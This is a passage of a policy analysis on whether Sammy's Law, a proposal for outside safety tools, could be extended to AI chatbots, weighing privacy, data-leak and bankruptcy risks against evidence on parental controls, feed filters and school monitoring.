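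S. 4159 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Britt was still campaigning for it in July (Knowles, 2026, *Britt pushes bipartisan Sammy's Law to give parents new online safety tools*). On 5 August a Senate panel unanimously approved the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The two chambers would have to reconcile it with the House package, which several senators had called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

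Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that lawmakers still hadn't agreed on a compromise as of October. Negotiators could add Sammy's Law to a late deal. Otherwise, both versions of the bill expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

A 2025 Texas bill, HB 4338, would also have required large social media platforms to provide this kind of real-time interface. Either version of Sammy's Law would override such state laws, because both bar states from imposing their own interface requirements on large social media platforms.

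### Would the definition cover a chatbot?

Both versions use nearly the same test for a "large social media platform". The service's terms must not prohibit use by children, defined as people under 17. A child must be able to share text, images or video with other users the child knows only through the service. The service must also have more than 100 million monthly users worldwide or more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The sharing condition suits a law prompted by a drug dealer on Snapchat, but it fits chatbots badly.

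| | ChatGPT | Meta AI inside Instagram | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms admit some under-17s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Child can share with strangers met there | Probably not | Yes, on Instagram | Probably, through its public feed |
| Large enough | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Covered | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |

A standalone chatbot like ChatGPT doesn't meet the bill's sharing requirement, because a 15-year-old using it exchanges messages with a model rather than another user. OpenAI complicated this in late 2025 by adding group chats, in which a teenager could meet a friend of a friend. But the bill excludes services on which strangers can reach a child only because somebody adds them to a message. Its drafters probably had ordinary messaging apps in mind, but the exclusion seems to fit ChatGPT's group chats too. OpenAI might also claim another exclusion, for services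 that mainly provide news or information, but it applies only if users can't send content directly to a child, and group chats let them do that.

Claude falls outside for a simpler reason, since Anthropic's terms set a minimum age of 18.

Meta AI inside Instagram is the chatbot most likely to be covered. Instagram meets every part of the bill's test, so the bill applies to whatever the child creates or receives through the account. That wording doesn't require a human sender, so the chatbot's replies should count. Meta could argue that its assistant is a separate service that appears in Instagram, and the FTC or a court would have to decide. The teenager could also avoid the bill's coverage by using Meta AI's own app.

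Character.AI added a public feed in 2025 where users can share their creations with strangers. That probably satisfies the sharing condition. But the company had only about 20 million monthly users in 2025 and far less than $1 billion in revenue.

The bill would cover a larger companion app with a similar feed, including private conversations, because it applies to the whole account once a service qualifies. A monitor could therefore warn a parent about a self-harm conversation on that app, but not on an otherwise identical app without a feed. A provider could avoid the law by keeping its feed in a separate app.

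### What an AI version would need

No bill in Congress, a state legislature or another country appears to require AI providers to allow outside safety tools, although there are so many chatbot bills that an obscure one could exist. The chatbot bills that have attracted attention put duties on the providers themselves. One example is the SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed in June (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). Even if Sammy's Law passed, a state could probably require standalone chatbots to allow outside tools, because the law would bar state versions only for large social media platforms. Other federal legislation might still block such a requirement.

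Drafters who wanted to extend Sammy's Law to AI would first have to replace the sharing condition. A possible substitute is the KIDS Act's definition of a chatbot, which in the Congressional Record text is an AI system, marketed and available to consumers, that converses in natural language and responds to what the user enters. This covers companion apps that run on another company's model. It might also cover an airline's customer service assistant, so drafters would need an exception for bots with a narrow commercial purpose.

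Such exceptions attract lobbying. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their main products. An exemption for "general-purpose assistants", for instance, would exclude ChatGPT and Gemini and leave the law covering companion apps.

A mandate would also have to drop the condition about terms of service. Otherwise a provider could avoid the mandate by raising its minimum age to 17 without checking anyone's age. The KIDS Act's online safety provisions apply when a platform knows, or should have known, that a user is a minor. The same standard in an access mandate would cover some teenagers who gave a false date of birth. It wouldn't cover teenagers who use a chatbot without an account, because their parents would have no account to connect a tool to.

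A threshold of 100 million users would cover the biggest assistants but miss most companion apps, and a monitored teenager could switch to one of those. A threshold of one million would cover many of these apps, but it would also make companies with a few dozen staff pay for an interface. OpenAI and Anthropic could adapt their existing compliance interfaces, while a small companion app would have to build one from scratch. A common technical standard, as in British open banking, would reduce the cost for small companies. The threshold could also depend on how many minors use a service, but that would give providers a reason to avoid finding out their users' ages.

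Sammy's Law covers only children, but drafters could fairly easily extend a mandate to adults. Adults who want a filter on their own chatbot accounts can consent for themselves, so there is no parent to verify.

A right to block is harder to apply to chatbots. A tool with the child's own powers can block a drug dealer on Instagram, but on ChatGPT there is nobody to block, and the tool could only delete chats and change settings, neither of which stops a harmful reply. To let outside tools hold back replies, drafters would have to require the provider to send each one to the vendor and wait, up to a set time limit, before showing it. It would be sensible to start with alerts and consider blocking once vendors had a track record.

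Even alerts would need different rules on timing. Hourly transfers are too slow for a teenager in crisis, so the provider should notify the tool of each new message. That would also help with deleted chats, because neither version of Sammy's Law makes clear whether a platform must hand over something the child deleted before the next transfer.

Short deletion deadlines cause the opposite problem. Rep. Erin Houchin, who sponsored a chatbot bill, told the House committee about a 14-year-old who died after months of conversations with a chatbot. A monitor that has to delete everything after five or 14 days would have trouble detecting a decline that slow, unless it could keep a brief risk score after deleting the messages. Neither version addresses whether that would be allowed.

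The list of harms that justify telling a parent would also need editing. The House list includes academic dishonesty, which the Senate version drops. Academic dishonesty would rarely come up on social media, but including it for chatbots could lead safety tools to check children's homework.

The largest choice is how much of the conversation leaves the provider. The monitor has to read both the teenager's messages and the chatbot's replies, but not the model's hidden reasoning. The vendor doesn't necessarily need a copy of the text. If its software ran on the provider's servers, as moderation tools do on Reddit's Devvit, it could send out only alerts. The vendor would then hold far less data that could leak, but it would depend more on the provider.

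## Would outside access make AI conversations less private and less secure?

The company that runs a chatbot can usually read its conversations, so they are already less private than many users assume. OpenAI's reviewers check some teenagers' chats before the company alerts a parent, and small companies may be much less careful with users' privacy. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Seewa AI, a companion chatbot that one developer, Noé Campo, built in three weeks. The site promised its nearly 400 users encryption, but Campo could read every conversation.

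An access mandate would let the safety tool's vendor, and often a parent, read AI conversations too. The question is how much risk this would add, and how much of that risk good rules could remove.

### Other people's data

On social media, a tool that reads a teenager's messages also reads what their friends wrote. Keller imagined a cousin who shares breastfeeding pictures with a short list of friends, one of whom hires a middleware company to sort their feed. Fukuyama said the company should not see the pictures. Keller thought this was good for privacy but had a serious drawback, because a middleware company on Facebook might then miss content from more than 80% of users. She found the alternatives clumsy. Asking every friend for consent would bring people constant requests from firms they had never heard of, and a lawsuit after a leak would not get the data back.

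Sammy's Law makes the opposite choice. The Senate bill covers whatever other people send to the child through the account, but the platform doesn't have to tell those people about the delegation. Gardner and Inserra worry that children will stop confiding in one another about serious problems if a friend's software might report them to the friend's parents. That would be a loss, since a friend is often the first person a teenager in trouble tells.

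Most of this objection doesn't apply to one-to-one chats with an AI, because no other person is in the conversation. But people ask chatbots for advice about each other. If a 15-year-old writes that her friend Maya has been cutting herself, the monitor holds information about Maya's health, and Maya will probably never know. Some users also paste in whole message exchanges and ask what the other person meant. ChatGPT's group chats do include other people, so a mandate would have to exclude those chats or accept the original problem.

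An alert that mentions only possible self-harm would protect Maya's privacy by not naming her, but it might lead the parent to think that their own daughter was the one in danger.

### What the teenager loses

A teenager may ask a chatbot about contraception, or whether they are gay, or whether what a stepfather does counts as abuse. They may be asking the chatbot because they can't ask at home. The law already protects some of this privacy in health care, where every American state lets at least older teenagers get treatment for sexually transmitted infections without a parent's consent.

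Zuckerman and Brickman repeat danah boyd's warning about abusive parents. They also point out that a service that harms one teenager's body image may connect another with LGBTQ+ support that their community lacks.

Children who review monitoring apps tend to dislike them. For *Safety vs. Surveillance* (2018), Arup Kumar Ghosh and colleagues analysed 736 reviews that children and teenagers had posted of 37 online safety apps. About three quarters gave the app one star, and many complained that it invaded their privacy and damaged their relationship with their parents. The study is better evidence of what children object to than of how many object, because the angriest children are probably the most likely to post a review. Many of the apps also restricted far more than a self-harm alert would.

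Monitoring can also drive teenagers to other chatbots, especially if they know they are being monitored, as they would under Sammy's Law. After Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives, and small developers competing to attract them. One developer said his core users were "16 to 25, give or take". Teenagers who leave a monitored ChatGPT account for such a site lose the monitoring and OpenAI's own safeguards.

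Sending alerts without transcripts considerably reduces the loss of privacy. The parent doesn't learn about a crush, an argument with a teacher or exactly what a teenager wrote on a bad night. But sometimes the topic alone reveals the secret. An alert labelled "sexuality" can out a teenager, and one labelled "abuse at home" might go to the abuser. The choice of which topics trigger an alert therefore matters at least as much as leaving out the transcript.

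Apple faced this problem in 2021, when it announced a feature that would blur nude pictures in a child's messages and notify the parents if a child under 13 looked anyway. The check ran on the phone, so Apple itself saw nothing. Critics warned that the notifications could reveal to hostile parents that a child was gay, and Apple released the feature that December without the notifications.

The case for telling someone is stronger when a teenager may be about to die. Even then, a parent who receives an alert without the transcript will probably ask to see the phone, so the transcript may not stay private for long. A mandate could let teenagers name another adult, such as an aunt, to receive the alerts. Some parents would object to paying for alerts that go to someone else, but this option would help teenagers who are in danger at home.

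### Reports to the police and government demands

Gardner and Inserra's main privacy objection to Sammy's Law is about what the vendor may do with a child's messages after reading them. Under the House bill, the vendor may disclose them to anyone, including the police, who is "reasonably able to prevent or lessen" a serious and imminent threat to a person's health or safety.

The clause permits disclosure without requiring it, but Gardner and Inserra argue that in practice it will work as a duty. If a child dies, the family's lawyers will ask why a vendor that was free to call the police didn't, and one such lawsuit could close a small company. Vendors would protect themselves by reporting anything that might be a threat, including jokes, because text conveys tone badly. They cite research connecting children's contact with the police to more illegal behaviour, less self-control and more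 arrests later. That research suggests that over-reporting is harmful even when the police take no action, although children who have frequent contact with the police may differ from other children in other ways.

The prediction is plausible. American health privacy rules give doctors a permission in almost the same words, and in 1976 California's supreme court held that psychotherapists can have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. Doctors don't call the police about every dark remark, but they usually know the patient, whereas a monitoring program has only the text. Chatbot conversations may include horror stories and role-play, and each false alarm could send police to someone's home.

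Gardner and Inserra would allow these disclosures only to a parent or guardian, who knows the child and can judge the context. This would prevent most over-reporting, but it would leave the vendor with nobody to tell when the parent is the threat. The 2025 Texas bill addresses this with a separate clause that lets vendors inform the authorities that receive reports of child abuse or neglect. A law could combine the two approaches by making parents the usual recipients, with exceptions for suspected abuse at home and immediate danger to life.

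Governments can also demand data that a vendor would rather keep private. Gardner and Inserra are particularly concerned about end-to-end encrypted messages, which the platform can't read and so can't hand over. If a safety vendor receives readable copies, officials can get them from the vendor, sometimes with an administrative subpoena, which doesn't require a judge's approval.

This part of the objection is weaker for AI because ChatGPT conversations aren't end-to-end encrypted, so a court can already order OpenAI to produce them. A third-party monitor would still give courts a second company to seek them from. That company probably has fewer lawyers than OpenAI to resist a demand, and it might hold copies of chats that the teenager has since deleted.

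### Leaks and misuse by outside tools

Parental-control software has a poor record of protecting data. For *Angel or Devil?* (2020), Álvaro Feal and colleagues examined 46 Android parental-control apps, with about 20 million installations in total, by analysing their code and recording what they sent out when run. Eleven per cent sent personal data without encryption, 34% collected and sent personal information without proper consent, and 72% shared data with outside companies, including advertising and analytics firms, that their privacy policies didn't mention. The apps may have improved since then, and these percentages count a little-used app the same as a market leader.

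Some failures have been much worse. In 2018 a security researcher found that TeenSafe, an app that let parents read a child's texts, had left a database open on the internet. It contained about 10,000 records, including unencrypted passwords to children's Apple accounts. TeenSafe required families to turn off two-factor authentication, so anyone with the password could log in.

Tools that copy AI conversations have already appeared, and one advertised itself as protection. Koi, a company that sells software for detecting dangerous browser extensions, searched for extensions that could read chats and send them elsewhere. Urban VPN Proxy, a free Chrome extension with more than six million users, was near the top of the results. It had a "Featured" badge, which Google gives only to extensions its staff have reviewed.

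Koi found that a version released on 9 July 2025 contained scripts for ten AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a user opened one of these services, its script intercepted traffic between the page and the network. It copied every prompt and reply, and the extension sent the copies to the company's servers. Users could stop this only by removing the extension. Chrome updates extensions automatically, so people who had installed a VPN months earlier got the new code without doing anything.

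The extension's "AI protection" feature warned users before they shared personal details with a chatbot, but the extension kept copying conversations even when users turned the warnings off. The consent screen presented the monitoring as part of the protection, while the privacy policy stated that the company disclosed prompts "for marketing analytics purposes" and shared browsing data with an affiliated data broker, BiScience. Koi found the same code in seven other listings from the publisher, including one called Urban Browser Guard, bringing the total to more than eight million users.

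Koi has a commercial interest in alarming people about extensions, but it described the method in detail and listed the extensions' identifiers, so other researchers could check its work. The publisher's own privacy policy also confirms that it collected the chats. The eight million figure counts users of the extensions, some of whom may never have opened a chatbot in that browser. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, describes other malicious Chrome extensions that took AI conversations from 900,000 users, and advises organisations to let staff install only extensions on an approved list.

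These extensions didn't need an AI provider's permission, so keeping official interfaces closed doesn't keep conversations away from bad vendors. Closed interfaces may even help those vendors, because families that want a monitoring tool have to choose among products that capture text from the keyboard, screen or browser. A registered vendor on an official interface would have a known owner and could lose its access if it misbehaved. But official approval can give families false confidence. Urban VPN kept Google's badge for months while it copied users' chats, including those with Google's Gemini.

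An official interface would also give attackers a new target. Gardner and Inserra cite a Gartner report that found the average API breach leaks at least ten times as much data as the average security breach. They also mention the 2023 breach of a T-Mobile API, which exposed 37 million accounts. These figures suggest that API breaches are large, but they don't show how likely such breaches are. OpenAI and Anthropic already run interfaces that export conversations for business customers, so for them a mandate would extend an existing risk.

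The vendor may be the weak point. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft, whose Drift chatbot connected to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, a company that stores sales and customer records. They used the tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies without breaking into Salesforce itself. A vendor that monitors 100,000 children would have to hold a similar token for each child.

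### Character.AI's chats in bankruptcy court

A company can also lose control of its data by going bankrupt. Character.AI, an AI provider, filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and proposed to sell users' chats among its assets. A failed monitoring company would have a similar collection, with the added problem that its customers had bought the product for safety.

Character.AI users had reason to expect confidentiality. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reported on a Justice Department filing that quoted the chatbot describing itself as "a safe, confidential space". But the company's privacy policy, which it had updated in July while looking for a buyer, allowed it to transfer personal information if someone bought the business. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*,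 argued that the court should pause the sale until the court knew how the company had built its models and whether the company should be allowed to sell them.

In mid-November, Character.AI signed a $10 million contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bid for an auction. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the contract depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent. Character.AI's privacy promises would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made none about what it would do afterwards. The buyer had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. The identity of its backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, became public only later, according to *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026).

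Forty-two attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The attorneys general argued that the buyer could use the chats however it liked, ignore requests to delete them, and resell them. The package also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. These scores came from a safety measure and were some of the most sensitive material in the sale. A monitoring company's main product would be a similar list of flagged users.

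By then the court had ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on how the sale would affect users. Lucy Thompson, a data privacy specialist, took the post (Nguyen, 2026, in *Keeping Kids Safe*).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, Character.ai denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said the chats would move so that users could keep their accounts and histories, and that the buyer would receive no under-18 accounts or associated data. This was a substantial concession to the attorneys general, who had asked for children's chats to stay out of any sale. But the buyer may still receive data from teenagers who registered as adults with a false date of birth. The court was due to consider the sale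 on 7 and 8 December.

A legal ban on selling data would bind safety vendors more strongly than a promise in a privacy policy. In an American bankruptcy, a court can approve a data sale that breaks the company's privacy policy once an ombudsman has been appointed, but not if someone shows that the sale would violate another law. The Senate version of Sammy's Law bans vendors from selling children's data, but it defines a sale only as an exchange for money and doesn't mention takeovers, so an investor might argue that buying the whole company is different from buying its data. Drafters could prevent this by requiring vendors that fail or change owners to delete all of a family's data unless the family agrees to the transfer.

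### Which safeguards help, and what they cost

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on the child's device | Leaks, bankruptcy sales, demands on the vendor | Smaller guard models; no alerts if the phone is off or the child removes the software |
| Sending parents categories instead of text | The teenager's privacy, other people's data | Parents can't tell a crisis from a joke |
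| Narrow permissions | Misuse, damage from stolen tokens | The tool can't change settings or look at older chats |
| Short retention | Leaks, bankruptcy sales, government demands | Slow declines are harder to detect |
| Audits | Poor security, undisclosed sharing | Money, which is hardest on new vendors |
| Ban on secondary use | Advertising, resale | Less data for improving the tool |

Processing messages on the teenager's phone would reduce the risk from outsiders the most. The provider would send each new message to the vendor's software on the phone, where a guard model would classify it, and only an alert would leave the phone. The vendor would have no collection of transcripts to leak, sell or hand over. Running the vendor's software on the provider's servers would have a similar benefit, but would make the tool somewhat less independent. Neither arrangement protects teenagers from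 their parents, who would get the same alert.

Giving parents categories instead of full conversations helps protect privacy, provided the vendor chooses the categories, since a label from OpenAI would not be an independent judgement. The vendor's software therefore needs the text, and the limit should apply to what it passes to the parent. A reasonable compromise might be to send a label and a level of urgency, with a short quotation only when someone's life seems to be at risk.

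Removing names from the text only partly protects privacy. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that detailed chats over several months can identify a person even without a name.

Narrow permissions can't fully protect privacy, because a tool that looks only for signs of self-harm still has to read all the text it receives. The provider can use technical controls to stop the tool from opening old conversations or uploaded files, or from changing settings. It can't stop the vendor from noticing other information in the text, so protecting that information depends on rules about how the vendor may use it.

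The Senate bill's five-day deletion rule doesn't cover what a vendor has disclosed to a parent. The vendor keeps that material until the child turns 17, the family asks for deletion or the FTC deregisters the vendor, so the records kept longest are those of a child's worst moments. A shorter limit would be better for privacy, though families may want the record for a doctor. Courts can also prevent deletion. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, and the order remained in force for months.

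Audits would probably have caught much of what Feal and colleagues found, since anyone who tests an app can see unencrypted traffic and undisclosed sharing. They are less reliable when a vendor changes its software afterwards, as Urban VPN did. The Senate bill requires the yearly audit to identify material changes and whether the vendor told users, but a harmful update could run for most of a year before the next audit. Regulators could add unannounced tests, such as creating accounts with invented conversations and checking where the text goes.

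The ban on secondary use burdens families the least. The Senate bill allows vendors to use data only to protect a child from harm. This limit is more useful than the bill's ban on sales because it would also stop a vendor from giving chats to an analytics firm in exchange for free services. It's less clear whether the limit would let a vendor train a better self-harm detector on the chats it monitors. Such training might protect children, but the vendor would have to keep the conversations longer or build them into a model that outlasts the deletion deadline. A law could allow the training only for families who separately agree to it.

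## How well have outside tools protected people on social media and in schools?

Outside tools can change what people see online, but there is little independent evidence that they prevent serious harm. The most careful experiments tested adults' social media feeds. The products closest to the self-harm monitor that the parent of the 15-year-old wants have been tested much less, and many claims about them come from the companies that sell them.

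### Re-ranked feeds

A browser extension can rearrange a social media page before the user sees it, so researchers can test a different feed without the platform's permission. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X for ten days during the American election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A total of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the study. The extension sent each person's feed to a server, where a language model checked it for posts that expressed attitudes such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. The extension then moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed the same.

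People who saw about 91% fewer of these posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party, on a 100-point scale, than their control group. People who saw more of them felt 2.5 points colder. In surveys that appeared in the extension as people scrolled, those who saw fewer of these posts reported feeling about five points less angry and four points less sad, also out of 100. These mood differences had disappeared by the final survey.

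The study's design is strong, because feeds were assigned at random and three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect from the extension. But the changed feeds lasted only a week, during a heated political season, and the study included only people who already had some politics in their feeds. Given the margin of error, the main effect could also be anywhere from almost nothing to about four points.

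*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test. The researchers changed Americans' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the same election, and compared five new ranking methods with the platforms' own. Across all five, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. The new methods had no detectable effect on wellbeing or on support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

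The method closest to a safety filter promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage. It did slightly better than average on polarisation and didn't measurably worsen people's experience. The complaints came mainly from people whose feeds had gained news or posts that challenged political stereotypes, so the added material may have caused them rather than the filtering.

About 17,000 people installed the extension, but the analysis covers only the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and answered a survey. The final survey drew 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But it describes people who were willing to keep using the extension. The effects were probably smaller because the extension didn't work in phone apps, where most people use social media.

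Both experiments show that outsiders can build a working filter for a large platform. But they are weak tests of how well such filters protect people, because both averaged results across ordinary adults, most of whom weren't being harassed. A tool like Block Party could greatly help someone who receives death threats even if it did almost nothing for the average user.

Filters that a platform runs itself show what a tool with full access might achieve. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each. The first filter hid an offensive comment only after somebody had reported it, and reduced views of such comments by only 12%, probably because many people had already read them. The second used a Google classifier to score each post as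 soon as someone wrote it, and reduced views of offensive posts by 95%.

Neither filter measurably changed how often people visited Nextdoor or how much they wrote, and neither led people to write fewer offensive posts. Grüning and Katsaros measured behaviour on the site and didn't ask users how they felt, so the trials don't show whether seeing fewer insults benefited anyone. The difference between 12% and 95% is still useful to anyone designing a chatbot interface, because a tool that gets messages late will miss most of its chances to block them, however good its classifier is.

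### Bluesky's feeds and labels

Bluesky is the closest thing to a trial of open access on a real social network. Anyone can build a feed for it or run a labeller, a service that tags posts as, for example, "rude" or "graphic" so that subscribers can hide them.

Developers have built many outside feeds for Bluesky, but most have few or no subscribers. For *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected data on 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 24 people who make them and two developers of feed-building tools. Only 49,069 of the feeds had any subscribers, half of those had three or fewer, and just 121 had more than 1,000. Bluesky doesn't publish who uses a feed, so Zhou and colleagues counted the people who had "liked" it, which probably misses some regular readers.

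Most of the Bluesky feeds studied closely just collect posts that contain chosen words or hashtags, on subjects such as gardening, board games or fan art. People value them for finding others with the same interests. Some feed makers filter out spam or misinformation, but safety is rarely the main purpose. Open access on Bluesky has therefore produced a wide variety of feeds, but it has not been shown to make people safer.

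Even on Bluesky, outsiders don't get all of the company's data. One tool developer complained to Zhou and colleagues that Bluesky's Discover feed could use data on clicks and views that weren't available to outside feeds. Bluesky has since begun to share more of this data. An access mandate for chatbots could leave a similar gap if it gave a monitor the text of a conversation but not, for example, a record that the teenager had regenerated a reply six times.

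Labellers are closer to safety tools. Within two months of Bluesky opening the system in 2024, outside services were issuing most of the labels, though some services sorted posts by topic or type instead of filtering out harm. Good measurements of labellers' accuracy are hard to find, and the best available figures are for Bluesky's own labeller, which applies to every user by default.

In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 posts that this labeller had marked in 2025 and agreed with it on about 84% of them. They then read 1,000 posts chosen at random and found that the labeller had caught only about 22% of the harmful ones. Its median time to label a post ranged from seven seconds for pornography to more than eight days for rudeness.

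The 22% is a rough figure. Bluesky labels only about one post in 100, so a random sample of 1,000 contains very few labelled posts, and the researchers themselves judged what counted as harmful. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the default service leaves many harmful posts for outside labellers to catch. Outside labellers struggle to reach users, who have to find them and subscribe, while Bluesky's own service applies to everyone from sign-up.

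Bluesky has also improved its own filtering. In October 2025 it began hiding toxic replies from strangers behind an extra click, and daily reports of antisocial behaviour then fell by about 79%, according to its 2025 transparency report (Bluesky, 2026). The company had no comparison group, and people can't report replies they never see, so the figure probably overstates the change in how users treat each other, but it is fair evidence that fewer people saw abuse.

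### Parental-control software

Research on parental controls is older and larger, but it covers a mix of products, most of them not much like a self-harm alert. Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone (2023), in *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?*, reviewed 40 studies published between 2010 and 2021, mostly from North America and Europe. Seventeen found benefits, such as less exposure to online risks or better family communication. Twelve found no effect, often because children could get around the controls. Eight linked the tools to conflict, distrust or a loss of privacy, and six found that they kept children from useful things, such as educational material or contact with friends. Some studies fall into more than one group.

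The count of seventeen against twelve doesn't show how strong the evidence is on each side, because the review gave a small set of interviews the same weight as a large survey. The review also ends before ChatGPT appeared. Stoilova and colleagues found little support for relying on parental controls alone, but parents valued them as part of a wider approach that included talking to their children. In one small study of children aged two to six in South Korea and the United States, settings worked better when the family had chosen them together.

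The review also describes tests of filtering software that the European Commission funded between 2013 and 2016. The filters were better at stopping pornography than other harmful material, performed poorly in languages other than English, and blocked a worrying amount of harmless content. Modern guard models are much more capable than those filters, so the specific results are out of date.

It is very hard to tell whether monitoring software makes children safer. Parents often install it because something has already gone wrong, which makes the software look harmful. Attentive parents may also be more likely to install it, and their children might have been safer even without it. A trial could settle this by randomly giving the tool to half of a group of families who wanted it, but no large trial of this kind appears to exist for self-harm alerts.

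Álvarez-García, Núñez and colleagues (2019) surveyed 3,360 people aged 11 to 18 in Spain for *The Effect of Parental Control on Cyber-Victimization in Adolescence*. Those whose parents restricted and supervised their internet use more were less likely to be victims of online aggression. Supervised teenagers also took fewer risks online, which accounted for part of the link. But the survey measured parental supervision in general rather than the use of software, and the link could also arise because cautious teenagers tend to have stricter parents.

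*Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* is the study closest to the parent's case. It looked at parents who had received a suicide-risk alert about their child from a monitoring app, and about a quarter of them said the alert had damaged the child's trust in them. That harm is serious because getting help for a suicidal teenager usually depends on the teenager being willing to talk. Most parents didn't report such damage, but the study covered only their immediate reactions, and their children, who tend to dislike such apps, might have answered differently.

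As alternatives to apps like Bark, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that parents agree an online safety plan with their child and make clear that the child can report something upsetting without getting into trouble. The academy's advice, last updated in July 2023, argues that teenagers need practice making their own decisions and that the apps give them little help with this. By its count, 89% of the features in such apps serve parental control and 11% help teenagers manage their own behaviour.

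This is sensible advice for the ordinary risks of growing up online. But the academy concedes that household rules don't seem to reduce children's exposure to those risks, so its preferred approach lacks strong evidence too. It accepts that some parents will use monitoring software, and asks them to combine it with open conversation. It doesn't discuss whether an app that sends alerts only in a suspected emergency should be judged differently. Such an app would let a teenager make far more of their own decisions than one that blocks websites or copies every message to a parent.

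### Monitoring in schools

Many American schools have gone further than most families by paying companies to scan what students write in their school accounts. Some of these products also cover what students type into chatbots on school devices. Gaggle, one of the largest of these companies, uses software to flag possible threats, self-harm and sexual material. Its staff review the flagged items before the company alerts the school.

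The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle had sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, according to records it obtained from the district. Gaggle's own staff had already reviewed the alerts, but school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. The records can't show how much the system missed, because nobody rechecked the writing it had passed as harmless.

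Counts of what happens after an alert are rarer. The Associated Press reported that nearly 500 alerts in Polk County, Florida, over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law on mental health emergencies. That is about one for every seven alerts, which suggests that adults believed many of the students were in real danger. The figures don't show how many of the hospitalisations prevented harm. Taking children to hospital against their will can also frighten them, and may discourage other students from writing down how they feel.

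In October 2025, a 13-year-old in DeLand, Florida, used a school device to ask ChatGPT how to kill his friend in the middle of class. Gaggle, a school monitoring program, flagged the message, and police arrested him. He said he had been joking about a friend who annoyed him. The software correctly detected what he had typed, but neither it nor a human reader could tell from the words alone whether he meant it.

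A 2023 study by RAND, an American research institute, examined AI-based suicide monitoring in schools, partly through interviews with school staff and health workers. Some staff said that alerts had led them to students they would not otherwise have known about. But RAND found no research that had comprehensively examined how the programs affect youth suicide prevention. The interviews suggest that at least some alerts reach adults who can help, which is a good reason to do that research.

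Vendors make much stronger claims. Gaggle has estimated that it helped save 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023, or more than 1,100 a year. Roughly 2,000 Americans of school age die by suicide each year, and Gaggle has been monitoring about six million of the country's 50 million or so public school students. At the national rate, about 240 of those six million would die by suicide each year. For Gaggle's estimate to be right, its students would have had to be several times as likely as other students to kill themselves if nobody had intervened. The estimate much more likely includes many students who were in distress but would have survived.

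Samuel Chapman's account of his son Sammy's death shows a plausible way a tool could help, and a legislator can reasonably treat it as a reason to look for evidence. But parents' testimony can't show how often a tool would work, or what downsides it would have for families whose children were never in danger.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a guard model reads 10,000 conversations, of which only 10 are dangerous. If it catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless ones, it will send 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 8%.

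Harmless conversations are so common that a small error rate among them produces more alerts than all the real dangers do, even though the tool isn't badly made. If danger were more common, a larger share of the tool's alerts would be correct at the same error rates.

| Dangerous conversations in 10,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
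| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |

In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the tool catches, and *f* its false alarm rate, then:

precision = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A vendor can therefore quote an accurate figure that misleads buyers. If it tested this tool on a sample in which half the conversations were dangerous, 99% of the tool's alerts would be correct. But for a family whose child is rarely or never in danger, almost all of the alerts would be false.

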